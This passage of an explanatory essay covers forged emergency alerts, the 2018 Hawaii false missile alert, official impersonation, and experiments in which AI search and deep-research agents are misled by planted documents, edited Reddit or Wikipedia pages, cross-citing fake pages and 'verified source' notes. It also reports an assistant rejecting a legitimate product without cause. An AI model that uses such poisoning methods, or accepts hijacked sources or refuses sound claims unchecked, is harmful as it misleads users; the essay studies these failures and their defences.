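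In *From Spoofing to Trust*, Abou Hasna, Chendeb and El Falou (2026) showed that forging an emergency alert takes little equipment. They built a fake 5G mast in a controlled setting using a laptop, a programmable radio and modified open-source software. All five devices they tested, four running Android and an iPhone 14 Pro, displayed the forged alerts. The alerts appeared before the phone tried to log in to the fake network, so the attackers needed no secret keys. The researchers also copied a real Saudi test alert in Arabic and English and added a link. On a locked phone, tapping the link brought up the unlock screen, and the page opened as soon as the user unlocked it.

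Forgers can also stop real warnings from reaching phones. In *You have been warned*, Bitsikas and Pöpper (2022) made phones store false information about a genuine mast, so that the mast seemed unavailable and its alerts didn't get through. They reported their findings to the mobile industry's association in February 2022. According to the FCC, the standards body that could fix the problem last published work on fake masts in 2023.

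The FCC exempted phones because nobody had reported a successful attack of this kind. The industry group ATIS questioned whether one could realistically work. The laboratory results show that one can work on phones close to a fake mast, though an attacker would still have to overpower real masts nearby and could reach only a limited area. The lack of reports is moderately reassuring, since a crowd that received a false alert would probably complain. But it is weaker evidence because the FCC also decided not to require phone companies to report intrusions.

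Abou Hasna and colleagues propose that a phone compare each alert with the broadcasts of neighbouring masts and flag any that comes from only one. A real warning normally goes out from many masts, while a forger may have only one transmitter. The check is cheap and needs no cryptographic keys, but an attacker with two transmitters could presumably pass it, and a phone in a valley with one mast would flag a genuine alert. It would also fail if an attacker got inside the phone company, since every mast would then carry the same forgery.

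### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

A false alert from an authorised sender passes every technical check. At 8:07 am on 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency told people across the state by phone, television and radio to take shelter from an incoming ballistic missile, but there was no missile. The agency never lost control of its systems, so the case is a good test of how fast a government can correct itself when no attacker is interfering.

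According to the FCC's preliminary account in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), a supervisor ran an unannounced drill at the change of shift, phoning the incoming officers and pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command. The recording he played said "exercise, exercise, exercise" at the start and the end but wrongly included "this is not a drill". The officer at the alert terminal reported hearing only the second phrase. He chose the live alert from a menu that mixed live and test messages, then clicked "yes" on a confirmation prompt that used the same words for both.

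| Time | Minutes after the alert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8:09 am | 2 | The agency's director told the governor that the alert was false |
| 8:12 am | 5 | The agency cancelled further transmission |
| 8:20 am | 13 | It denied the threat on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8:24 am | 17 | The governor shared the denial, having been delayed because he didn't know his Twitter password |
| 8:27 am | 20 | Staff met to discuss a correction through the alert systems |
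| 8:31 am | 24 | An official began creating the correction |
| 8:45 am | 38 | The correction went out to phones and broadcasters |

The agency knew within two minutes that the alert was false, but took another 36 to work out how to tell people. Cancelling an alert only instructs equipment to stop repeating it and doesn't remove the message from phones or send an all-clear. The agency had no procedure or prepared text for a correction. Staff also called FEMA to ask which category of message to use, which took 45 seconds to settle once they got through.

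Residents who tried to check the alert by phone often couldn't get through. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018) describes jammed emergency lines, many unanswered 911 calls, and mobile networks so busy that key officials couldn't reach one another. The false alert had itself caused the congestion that made it hard to check by phone. The agency's staff had access to a government service that gives emergency calls priority, but none reported using it.

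The agency first denied the alert after 13 minutes, about as quickly as the Polish government denied the mobilisation story and the SEC first denied its false bitcoin post. All three denials went out on social media. Many people in Hawaii who received the alert on their phones wouldn't have been following the agency there. McGinnis (2018) therefore told senators in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that agencies must issue corrections over the same systems that carried the false alert, as well as by other means.

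Hawaii then required two trained officers to validate every alert and test, and prepared a template for correcting false alerts. It also suspended missile drills and asked its software supplier to separate test messages more clearly from live ones. McGinnis argued that a second approval would have prevented the false alert, because only one officer believed the threat was real. That is right for this case, but the other officers recognized the drill because they had heard the word "exercise". Without that word in the recording, two officers could have approved the same false alert.

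A prepared correction also creates a risk, because an attacker with access to the system could send it during a real emergency to tell people that the danger was over. The two-officer rule should apply to corrections as well, and the second officer should approve from a separate device so that one infected computer can't supply both approvals. This would add some seconds, a short delay compared with the 14 minutes that Hawaii's agency took to create and send its correction.

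Fowlkes (2018) told the House of Representatives in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* that the episode had damaged the credibility of alerts, but gave no measurement of the damage.

### When an official gets in touch privately

Officials also phone and text people directly, without a gateway or signature to authenticate them. In May 2025 the FBI warned that since April impostors had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials, often to other officials and their contacts. A second FBI warning that December, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), traced such activity back to 2023 and listed officials' relatives and acquaintances among the targets.

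The impostors usually open with a subject the target knows well and quickly suggest moving to an encrypted app such as Signal. There they may propose a meeting with the president, hint at a seat on a company's board or discuss trade policy. Later they ask for things such as a passport copy, a money transfer or an authentication code that lets them copy the target's contacts.

The FBI advises anyone who gets a message from someone claiming to be an official to find that official's phone number independently and call it before replying. If an acquaintance writes from a new number or app, it recommends confirming the change through a contact method the recipient already trusts. It also tells families to agree on a secret word and warns against sharing authentication codes.

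The FBI reports no tests of these steps, so the case for them rests on how the fraud works. Calling back should defeat an impostor who has only a cloned voice, because the real official answers the call. It can fail when the impostor controls the real number, as the thieves did after the SIM swap against the SEC. According to the FBI's May warning, an impostor's malicious link can also give attackers control of a target's account, which they can then use to write to contacts who already trust that address. A secret word still works in that case, unless the stolen account contains it.

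The FBI's advice to listen closely to a caller's tone and word choice looks weaker, because the agency admits that cloned voices can sound nearly identical to real ones. Most listeners can't reliably recognise a clone, so someone who listens carefully and hears nothing wrong may become more confident that a fake call is real.

Scammers have also posed as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, using AI-generated videos to lure people who had already lost money to fraud, according to a July 2026 update from the FBI. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Warns of Deepfake Videos Impersonating IC3 Leadership* reports that the centre has no social media presence, so any account in its name must be fake. People can apply that rule without judging whether a video is real, and scammers have no official account to hijack. An agency that has to reach the public during a disaster can't easily stay off social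 media.

### Fact-checkers who work for one side

Some governments also run units that label claims about them as false. India's Press Information Bureau, the central government's press office, set up a fact-check unit in 2019. During the fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, the unit exposed deepfakes of India's own commanders. It was well placed to do this because it could ask the officers what they had said and compare suspicious clips with the government's original recordings.

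The unit also belonged to one of the warring governments, which affected what people could learn from its corrections. That month, for example, users shared a photograph of a wrecked aircraft as proof that Pakistan had shot down an Indian Rafale fighter. The unit correctly identified it as a picture of a MiG-21 that crashed in India in 2021. Some readers probably concluded that India had lost no aircraft. On 31 May, India's chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, acknowledged that the country had lost jets but did not say how many. He rejected Pakistan's claim to have shot down six.

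A government unit's corrections can each be accurate and still mislead as a set, because the unit has good reason to expose a false report of its own side's defeat and much less reason to correct a false report of victory, such as the supposed destruction of Karachi's port. Its findings are most useful when they include evidence outsiders can examine, like the earlier appearance of the crash photograph. A bare statement that a video of a general is fake carries less weight, since a government embarrassed by a genuine recording would issue the same statement.

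In 2023 the Indian government tried to give such findings legal force by changing its internet rules. Platforms would risk losing their protection from lawsuits if they left up material about the government's business that an official fact-check unit had marked as false. The Supreme Court suspended the bureau's unit from this role in March 2024, and the Bombay High Court struck down the rule that September. The unit can still publish its findings.

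### Correcting the government itself

McGinnis's principle that a correction should follow the same route as the falsehood works only if the sender wants to correct it. The White House showed no wish to correct the altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong that it had posted, so others who wanted to correct it had to use another channel, with a different audience.

Another part of the government can expose a falsehood by accident, as Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem did by posting the unaltered photograph. Correcting one deliberately from inside the government is riskier. In September 2019, President Trump wrote that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and about 20 minutes later the National Weather Service's Birmingham office posted that the state would see no impact. The head of the service later said the forecasters had been answering worried callers and didn't know the claim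 came from the president. Trump then showed reporters a forecast map on which someone had extended the danger area into Alabama with a marker pen. Two days later, the weather service's parent agency issued an unsigned statement criticising the Birmingham office. The forecasters had been right, and the public could check their post against the published forecasts.

American courts offer limited help. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for many kinds of harm by its employees, but not for libel or slander. A defendant can still raise a false picture in a criminal case. Armstrong's lawyer did so in court filings, according to *Civil rights lawyer says White House posted doctored photo of her*, an automated news summary from The Gentle Light. A judge can act to keep the trial fair, but that would do little to correct the false impression among people who saw the picture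 online and never hear about the case.

Without a second version to compare, journalists would have depended on witnesses and on the person depicted. Armstrong's lawyer Jordan Kushner, who was present at the arrest, told The Intercept (2026) that she had been "calm, rational, and dignified", but readers could discount that as a lawyer defending a client. Fortune (2026) reported that Armstrong released her own video of the arrest the day after the White House's post. The video, a kind of recording most people under arrest don't have, was better evidence than either photograph because it showed the events in sequence and didn't come from the government.

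## AI systems that read and check the news

At 1:07:50 pm on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account posted, "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." Share prices immediately began to fall. According to Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost 143 points, or 1%, in two minutes. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* reports that the S&P 500, a broader index, lost $136.5 billion in value. The Associated Press (2013) reported that stocks, bonds and oil were back near their earlier prices by about 1:13 pm, while Dawn reported that the Dow had recovered all its losses by 1:18 pm.

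MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reports that phishing attempts on the AP's corporate network preceded the takeover. *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016), an analysis of that day's trading in Toronto, reports that the first clear corrections came from two journalists' own accounts, at 1:10:02 and 1:10:06 pm. Prices reversed direction at about that time. ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) reports that Twitter suspended the hijacked account only after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets.

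How much of the fall trading programs caused is disputed, though many people blamed them. Joe Saluzzi of the brokerage Themis Trading thought programs might have read the tweet and sold. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, thought people had sold first. Hunsader points out in Gandel's *Tweet Retreat* (2013) that the fastest trading firms did not react until 15 seconds after the tweet, although most programs respond within milliseconds. On his account, programs built to follow the market then joined in and made the selling much faster.

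The 15-second gap is decent evidence against programs that sell as soon as they read a headline, but it doesn't rule out slower ones that waited for retweets to build up. Because the Toronto records are timed only to the second and group each broker's clients together, they can't show whether slower programs were involved. Either way, a program that sells because others are selling acts on the false report without assessing the Associated Press as a source.

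Adam Sussman of the research firm Tabb Group thought people had played only a minor part, because professional investors would look for a matching report from Bloomberg or Thomson Reuters before selling. Today's AI assistants can make the same check by searching the web and comparing what they find, but experiments in 2025 and 2026 suggest that they often do it badly.

### How an assistant answers a news question

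Suppose an attacker puts a false notice on the interior ministry's website saying that the northern border crossing is closed. A few minutes later, someone asks an assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini whether the crossing is open. The assistant goes through roughly these steps, though products differ.

| Step | What happens | Where reputation enters | What happens to the hijacked page |
|---|---|---|---|
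| Search | The model writes queries and sends them to a search engine | The developer may allow only approved sites | The ministry is probably on the list |
| Ranking | The search engine orders the results | Well-known sites tend to rank higher | It inherits the ministry's position |
| Selection | The model chooses which results to open | Training has linked some names with reliability | The name and address are genuine |
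| Weighing | The model compares what the pages state | Official and named sources tend to win | The false notice gets the ministry's credit |
| Summary | The model writes an answer, usually with links | The link lends the ministry's name to the answer | A user who follows the link finds the same notice |

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a search result as typically consisting of an address, a title, a short extract and sometimes the text of the page. All of these would look normal for the hijacked page, and none would show who was logged in when the notice went up. In the search results stored for the paper's experiments, about 30% of the ordinary pages offered only the extract, because of paywalls and blocks on automated reading. A model that sees only an extract will miss a correction further down the page.

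*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) distinguishes four outcomes for a page the system retrieves: its content appears in the answer with a link, its content appears without a link, its link appears without its content, or neither appears. A false claim that appears without a link is the hardest for a user to check, because the ministry's name may have influenced the model without appearing in the answer.

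A data void is a topic that few pages cover, so an attacker's page has little competition. A false news flash creates one automatically. When the Polish Press Agency's hijacked wire announced a mobilisation at 14:00, no other outlet could yet have denied it, and an assistant asked at 14:05 might have found only one source, the national news agency. The agency's subscribers then received a cancellation, but assistants don't normally send corrections to users whose questions they have already answered.

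### Whether the name outweighs the story

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outlet's name affects which news a language model selects, using 12 models from six developers. In one experiment, the researchers gave the models pairs of stories with the same meaning under different outlets' names and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. If only the content had counted, each outlet would have won about half the time. Instead, the larger models strongly preferred particular outlets, and models with strong preferences mostly ranked the outlets alike.

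For a second experiment, the researchers collected coverage of 3,855 real events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. They hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them between articles. Showing the names changed which articles the models chose. After a swap, the models often chose a right-leaning outlet's article because it now carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

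Swapping the labels is similar to a takeover, since the model is given text under the name of a trusted outlet that didn't write it. But the articles were genuine news, and the models were choosing an article, not deciding whether a claim was true. Favouring a reputable outlet is also sensible when the question is about journalistic standards. The models tested were modest compared with those available in late 2026, with GPT-4.1 Mini among the strongest, but the larger ones had stronger preferences, so newer models may have them too.

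Some models also failed to connect an outlet with its social media account. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when the researchers gave its name, but only 53% when they gave its X handle. Hijacking an outlet's website may therefore influence some assistants more than hijacking its social media account.

Most of the 13 downloadable models tested in *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. The study gave the models two conflicting statements about an invented person, building or event, each attributed to an invented source. When the models could answer that the question couldn't be decided, which was the right answer, most still usually picked one of the two statements. An assistant that behaves this way would favour a hijacked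 ministry's statement over that of a lorry driver at the open crossing.

*Confident but Conflicted* (2026) found that four models moved slightly towards clearly false claims as the named source became more prestigious, and moved most when the source was the World Health Organization. With absolutist claims, the models became more resistant as the source's authority grew. If models respond to outlandish announcements the same way, this resistance might offer some protection when a trusted channel is hijacked to make one, but it would not protect against a changed casualty figure.

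*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) reports the largest effects. Kumar and Chopra asked eight models trivia questions, then asked them again with a short note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source." In seven of the models, including GPT-5.4 but not Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been right. Most models yielded to the note more than to a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer.

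Developers have worked to stop models from automatically agreeing with users, so Kumar and Chopra looked for a mechanism shared by agreement with users and agreement with sources. In three models, suppressing the internal signal associated with source notes cut agreement with a wrong source by 65 to 80 percentage points, but had far less effect on agreement with a wrong user. Training a model to disagree with its user therefore won't necessarily make it question a news agency.

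These figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary use. According to the note, someone had already verified the answer, and it isn't unreasonable for a model to accept that. The experiment also gave the model the note at the start, so it didn't test whether the model would have searched for a second opinion.

Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models more than 220,000 prompts containing true and false claims, with real, invented or no citations. Adding any citation raised the models' error rates, but the prestige of the cited journal or venue made almost no difference. Their results may differ from those of Khan and colleagues because they varied the prestige behind a single claim, while Khan and colleagues made models choose between outlets. Any citation seems to lend a claim weight, and the outlet's name seems to matter more when two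 sources compete.

### One false page among true ones

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested whether AI agents look for more sources when the ones they find conflict, as a careful reader would. They built four miniature internets containing 15,476 articles about invented people and events, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. The agents could search and read almost without limit. In half the trials, the researchers put one detailed false article at the top of the first page of results, while true accounts were available elsewhere.

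GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and that of OpenAI's o3 from 48.4% to 16.7%, when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.6 searches and page views per question with the article and 6.5 without it, so it did almost no extra checking when sources conflicted. The models reported high confidence in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, though this was a small sample from one of the four worlds. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and the models had no instructions to compare sources, so a newer agent with better instructions might do much better.

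Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models relied too heavily on the top result, but they didn't test other positions. Two other teams did, and found that rank made little difference. The false article's content may have mattered more. In an example from *MIRAGE* (2025), a model had a genuine Reuters report of a plane crash and a planted document that cited invented findings by American aviation authorities. It preferred the planted document, which was more detailed, and dismissed the Reuters version as "evolving, conflicting early accounts". Planting false documents worked less well as the researchers added more correct ones.

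One planted document can lead an AI research agent to a false conclusion. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested deep research agents, which search in many steps and then write a report. The study gave 100 tasks to two open-source agent systems, each running on three language models, and added documents supporting a false conclusion to the material the agents could retrieve. No report reached the false conclusion without these documents, but on average 54.7% did with one and 61.0% did with three. Adding more than three did not raise the figure.

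The apparent source mattered, but less than the format. Three documents in the style of research papers misled 61.0% of reports when attributed to a high-authority institution and 46.2% when attributed to a low-authority one. News articles misled 44.0% and social media posts 37.5%. A language model drew up the list of institutions, so the experiment measured the effect of an impressive-sounding name, not of an established reputation.

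Timing made the largest difference. Documents present from the start misled 40.5% of reports, while those that arrived just before the agent began writing misled 85.5%. An agent that finds a false report early may still find something that contradicts it. A briefing written in the minutes after a hijack would be closer to the late-arrival case.

A document stayed in the set only if five models, including the three that ran these agents, had each searched for evidence and judged it misleading. Those three models then accepted many of the documents while writing reports. Detecting a false document seems to depend on someone asking the model to check it, and a user who trusts the source has little reason to ask.

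Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, reached the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. The gap between high- and low-authority sources was much wider for this product, at 54% against 8%. The researchers had to supply the documents as local files, and an agent may trust a file from its user more than a page it finds online.

An attacker can edit a page that an AI agent already relies on instead of planting a whole document. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that agents writing about common topics kept returning to the same pages on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. As few as 13 words on one such page could get agents to retrieve the planted text in 57% to 76% of runs and cite it in 38% to 51% of reports. The Ghostwriter hackers used a similar approach when they rewrote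 old articles on real Polish sites.

### Fake authority and fake agreement

Chen and colleagues compared two ways to fool a search agent: a page that looks authoritative and several pages that seem to agree. They asked 13 models for recommendations in health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced up to three of the top search results with pages promoting a particular product or service. In the most elaborate version, one page posed as an authority, a review cited it, and a forum post cited both. This is a small artificial case of circular confirmation. The table shows how often some of the models recommended the promoted product or service.

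| Model | One fake institutional page | Three fake pages that agree | Three fake pages that cite one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Average of all 13 | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

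The choice of model mattered most. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model in Kumar and Chopra's test to ignore the "verified source" note, but it was among the easiest to mislead here, so resistance to one kind of false authority doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

Attacks succeeded more often when more sources backed them, but repeating the same source didn't help. In a test by Schuster and colleagues, however, showing one social media user's claim twice made all 13 models favour it over a government agency's. Much of the difference is probably because their models were smaller and had to answer at once without reasoning. Either kind of system would treat copies of a wire story on ten newspapers' websites as different sources.

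AI systems can also be too sceptical. In a side test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised against OpenClaw, a real software product, in eight of ten cases where nobody had planted anything. An assistant equally wary of news would sometimes reject a true report.

Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker can't control real, reputable sites, such as government domains or Wikipedia. The most resistant models may have succeeded partly because they found no other source that mentioned the product or its backers. A false dispatch on a national news agency's own wire would not give them that clue.

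### Audits of assistants in use

The broadest test of AI assistants on real news comes from public broadcasters. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), professional journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of answers, and 20% had major inaccuracies. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers.

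Broadcasters lose readers to AI assistants, so they have some reason to judge them severely, and the products have changed in the year since the audit. The audit also looked for ordinary mistakes, not the effects of a hijack, so an assistant that accurately summarised a hijacked page and linked to it would score well on sourcing. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) makes a similar point about technical benchmarks, on which a system that answers faithfully from a planted document scores well.

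Audits of how often chatbots repeat state propaganda have produced very different figures. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in about a third of their answers. A study published later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review found such claims in about 5% of answers from four chatbots. NewsGuard used some leading questions and some written as if by propagandists, which probably raised its figure. The later study suggested that chatbots cite Pravda sites mainly when little else has been published on a topic. Neither audit shows how chatbots treat a hijacked outlet, because the Pravda sites have no good reputation to exploit.

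People also ask chatbots whether war footage is real. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, X's chatbot Grok identified old footage from Khartoum's airport, in Sudan, as a missile strike on a Pakistani airbase. That August it made the opposite mistake with a trusted source, telling users that a new Agence France-Presse photograph of a starving girl in Gaza was years old and came from Yemen. This error also gave people who wanted to dismiss the photograph an apparently neutral reason to do so. These are individual cases and don't give an error rate.

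### Checks that developers offer

OpenAI and Anthropic both let businesses that build on their models restrict web searches to approved sites. This is a good defence against lookalike sites and invented outlets, but it doesn't help when a national news agency is hijacked, because the agency would be on almost any list. A short list could make things worse by excluding the local site or foreign broadcaster that contradicts the hijacked page.

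Assistants also show links, often several for one answer. Readers can't tell from the number of links or the outlets' names whether the outlets got the story independently.

Some AI agents ask for approval before they take an important action, such as buying something or sending an email. Meta's support assistant had no such step when it sent password-reset links to strangers. Human approval limits the damage from obvious errors, but the approver usually sees the agent's summary and a link to a genuine site. An officer asked to approve a travel warning based on the ministry's notice would have no more reason than the agent to doubt the notice. The request would help more if the agent stated in it that the claim of a closure came from one source and that it had found no independent report.

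Researchers have tested more active defences with mixed results. Zhu and colleagues instructed their agents to treat retrieved information as unverified until other evidence supported it. In one of the agent systems, this cut the share of misled reports from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. Having a second agent check the finished report instead cut the share to 20–58%. Using both defences cut it to 15% for one model but left another at 62%, worse than with either defence alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated material as the first, so it could find the false document again and take it as support.

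Schuster and colleagues retrained a small model to ignore repetition, which reduced the effect of repeated claims by up to 79% while keeping most of its preference for official sources. This is useful against a flood of social media posts, but the model would still favor claims from a ministry's hijacked channels.

No published experiment appears to have tested any of these safeguards against a false report on a real, reputable outlet's own site. The EBU and BBC have asked developers to publish regular results for each language and market, but even those would mostly measure everyday errors. Researchers could run such a test without hacking anyone. Zhu and colleagues avoided putting falsehoods online by adding their documents to the agents' private search material, and the same method could be used to show agents a false dispatch under the Polish Press Agency's real address. Researchers could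 then vary whether other outlets were silent, repeated the story or denied it, and record whether the agent mentioned that it had only one original source. The test would also need true but surprising dispatches from the same agency, because otherwise an agent that rejected all dramatic news would get a perfect score.

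## Independent and out-of-band confirmation

An AI agent that opens another page before answering and a reader who phones a ministry about a strange announcement both have to decide how much the new source adds. Its agreement is strong evidence if it would probably have exposed an error in the original, but adds nothing if it would have made the same error for the same reason.

### What another report adds

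Suppose a national news agency reports that the government has ordered a mobilisation. In this invented example, a real order comes on one day in 10,000. The agency always reports a real order, and on one day in 10,000 it reports a false one because of a hijack, a mistake or a lie.

Over 100 million days, the agency would report about 10,000 real mobilisation orders and about 10,000 false ones. A reader who sees the dispatch and knows nothing else should therefore think it about 50% likely to be true. The agency is very reliable, since it reports a false order only about once in 27 years, but real mobilisations are just as rare.

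The same reasoning works for any combination of reports. Let *p* be the probability of a real order on a given day, *a* the chance of seeing these reports if the order is real, and *b* the chance of seeing them if there is no order. Then:

probability that the order is real = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

| What the reader sees | *a* | *b* | Probability that the order is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's report alone | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
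| Reports from the agency and an independent broadcaster | 1 | 1 in 100 million | 99.99% |
| Both reports, when 10% of false reports have a cause that affects both channels | 1 | About 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| Both reports, when the broadcaster copies the agency | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| The agency's report, while a broadcaster that carries 95% of real orders stays silent | 0.05 | About 1 in 10,000 | 5% |

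The shared cause matters so much because two independent channels would rarely carry the same false order by coincidence. That would happen on one day in 100 million, but if 10% of false reports have a shared cause, it happens about a thousand times as often. Adding more channels with the same weakness doesn't help. If the shared cause affected ten channels at once, ten matching reports would still leave the claim only about 91% likely to be true. That figure would be 99% if 1% of false reports had a shared cause, and 67% if half of them did.

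Nobody can look up how often two channels carry the same false report, and an attacker can raise that rate. Two newsrooms seldom make the same mistake on the same afternoon by accident, but someone who wants people to believe a false mobilisation order has good reason to attack both. A reader should therefore ask how hard it would be for one attacker to compromise both channels.

Silence from other outlets is also evidence, but its value depends on how much time has passed. If half of broadcasters would carry a real order within ten minutes, a broadcaster's silence after ten minutes lowers the probability that the order is real only from 50% to 33%. If 95% would carry it within an hour, silence after an hour lowers that probability from 50% to 5%. The Polish Press Agency's subscribers could have inferred very little about the 14:00 dispatch from other outlets' silence at 14:05.

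The result also depends on how likely the event was beforehand. In a country on the edge of war, the chance of a real order on a given day might be one in 100, and a single report from the same agency would then be 99% likely to be true. But attackers also prefer tense moments, and if false orders became a hundred times more common as well, the figure would fall back to about 50%.

### How many sources are enough

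Engineers have a similar problem when they run several copies of a program, some of which may fail or fall under an attacker's control. They use a counting rule that needs no probabilities. If at most *f* sources can be false, then *f* + 1 matching reports include at least one honest one, so the claim they agree on is true. Asking 2*f* + 1 sources guarantees at least *f* + 1 honest reports. *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) gives this as the reason for taking the majority's answer.

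Suppose a traveller wants to know whether the northern border crossing is closed and assumes that at most one source is false (*f* = 1). Two matching reports are then enough. If the traveller asks three sources, such as the ministry, the neighbouring country's border service and a lorry driver at the crossing, at least two will be honest. Journalists who insist on two sources for a story in effect assume that *f* = 1.

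Some sources may not answer in time. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) shows that a system that can't wait for every reply needs 3*f* + 1 copies to tolerate *f* faulty ones. With four sources, at most one of them faulty (*f* = 1), the traveller can decide after three replies. Even if the missing source is honest but slow and one of the three replies is false, the other two will be honest and agree.

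Fewer sources are needed if they can fail only by going silent. In that case, Schneider notes, *f* + 1 sources are enough to tolerate *f* failures, because any source still transmitting is correct. If a radio station loses power, for example, listeners need only one other working station. But a hijacked station keeps broadcasting, so a listener who hears two stations contradict each other needs a third to determine which is correct.

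The rule assumes that each failure affects only one source. Castro and Liskov explain that, against a deliberate attacker, this requires each machine to run different software and have a different password and a different administrator. If ten newspapers print one news agency's story, a single false dispatch makes ten sources false, and a reader would need eleven matching reports to be sure that at least one was honest. Readers rarely know *f*, so they have to work out which sources could fail together before they count.

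### What apparently separate sources share

| What the sources share | How they fail together | Example | What a reader can look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A news agency's wire | Every subscriber prints the same false dispatch | The Polish Press Agency's mobilisation story | A credit to the agency, or identical wording |
| A clip or image | Each outlet describes the same fake | The video of Pakistan's military spokesman admitting losses | Any detail that isn't in the clip |
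| A platform | An intruder with staff powers can post from any account | The Twitter breach of 2020 | Confirmation somewhere other than the platform |
| A login provider, device or staff member | One stolen login opens several channels | Possibly the Czech prime minister's account and his alliance's | Usually nothing that outsiders can see |
| A delivery route | Every channel shows the attacker's material | The streaming boxes in the United Arab Emirates | The same outlet on another device and network |
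| An AI model | Several assistants give the same wrong answer | Models from different companies on exam questions | The original evidence behind the answer |

Technical checks can also share dependencies. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* points out that a watermark and a signed record from one provider may rely on the same account system and key registry. It recommends grouping such signals instead of counting each as separate evidence. It also proposes testing a conclusion by removing one dependency and seeing how much support remains. Readers can do something similar by asking which of the reports would still have support if the clip were fake.

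The AI model is the newest entry in the table and the easiest to overlook, because asking a second chatbot feels like asking a second person. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

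Taking a vote among models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled 15 models on legal questions and took the majority answer, which was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the majority often outvoted it. A lone dissenting answer is therefore probably a better reason to keep checking than a majority is to stop.

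Choosing models that differ from one another helps a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently 38 models generate text by measuring how well two models' answers compress when joined. Under majority voting, groups of five models chosen for diversity on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The models were answering exam questions without searching for news. Assistants that search the web can rely on the same hijacked page, in addition to sharing training.

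People also find it hard to discount reports that repeat the same source. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed participants mock social media posts about genetically modified crops from different news outlets. For some participants, each outlet quoted a different expert, while for others nearly all quoted the same one. Confidence rose by about the same amount in both groups over the first four posts on the favoured side. By the tenth, it was still rising among people who had seen different experts, but had levelled off among those who had seen one expert repeated.

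The experiments were small, with 132 and 146 people in the final samples, but the pattern is worrying for breaking news. A reader may see three or four reports in the first few minutes, and at that number participants treated repetition much like independent agreement. The posts in the experiments always named the expert. The Indian outlets that reported the Pakistani spokesman's supposed admission often didn't mention that it came from a viral clip, which made it harder for their readers to recognize the shared source.

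### Trials of readers who check for themselves

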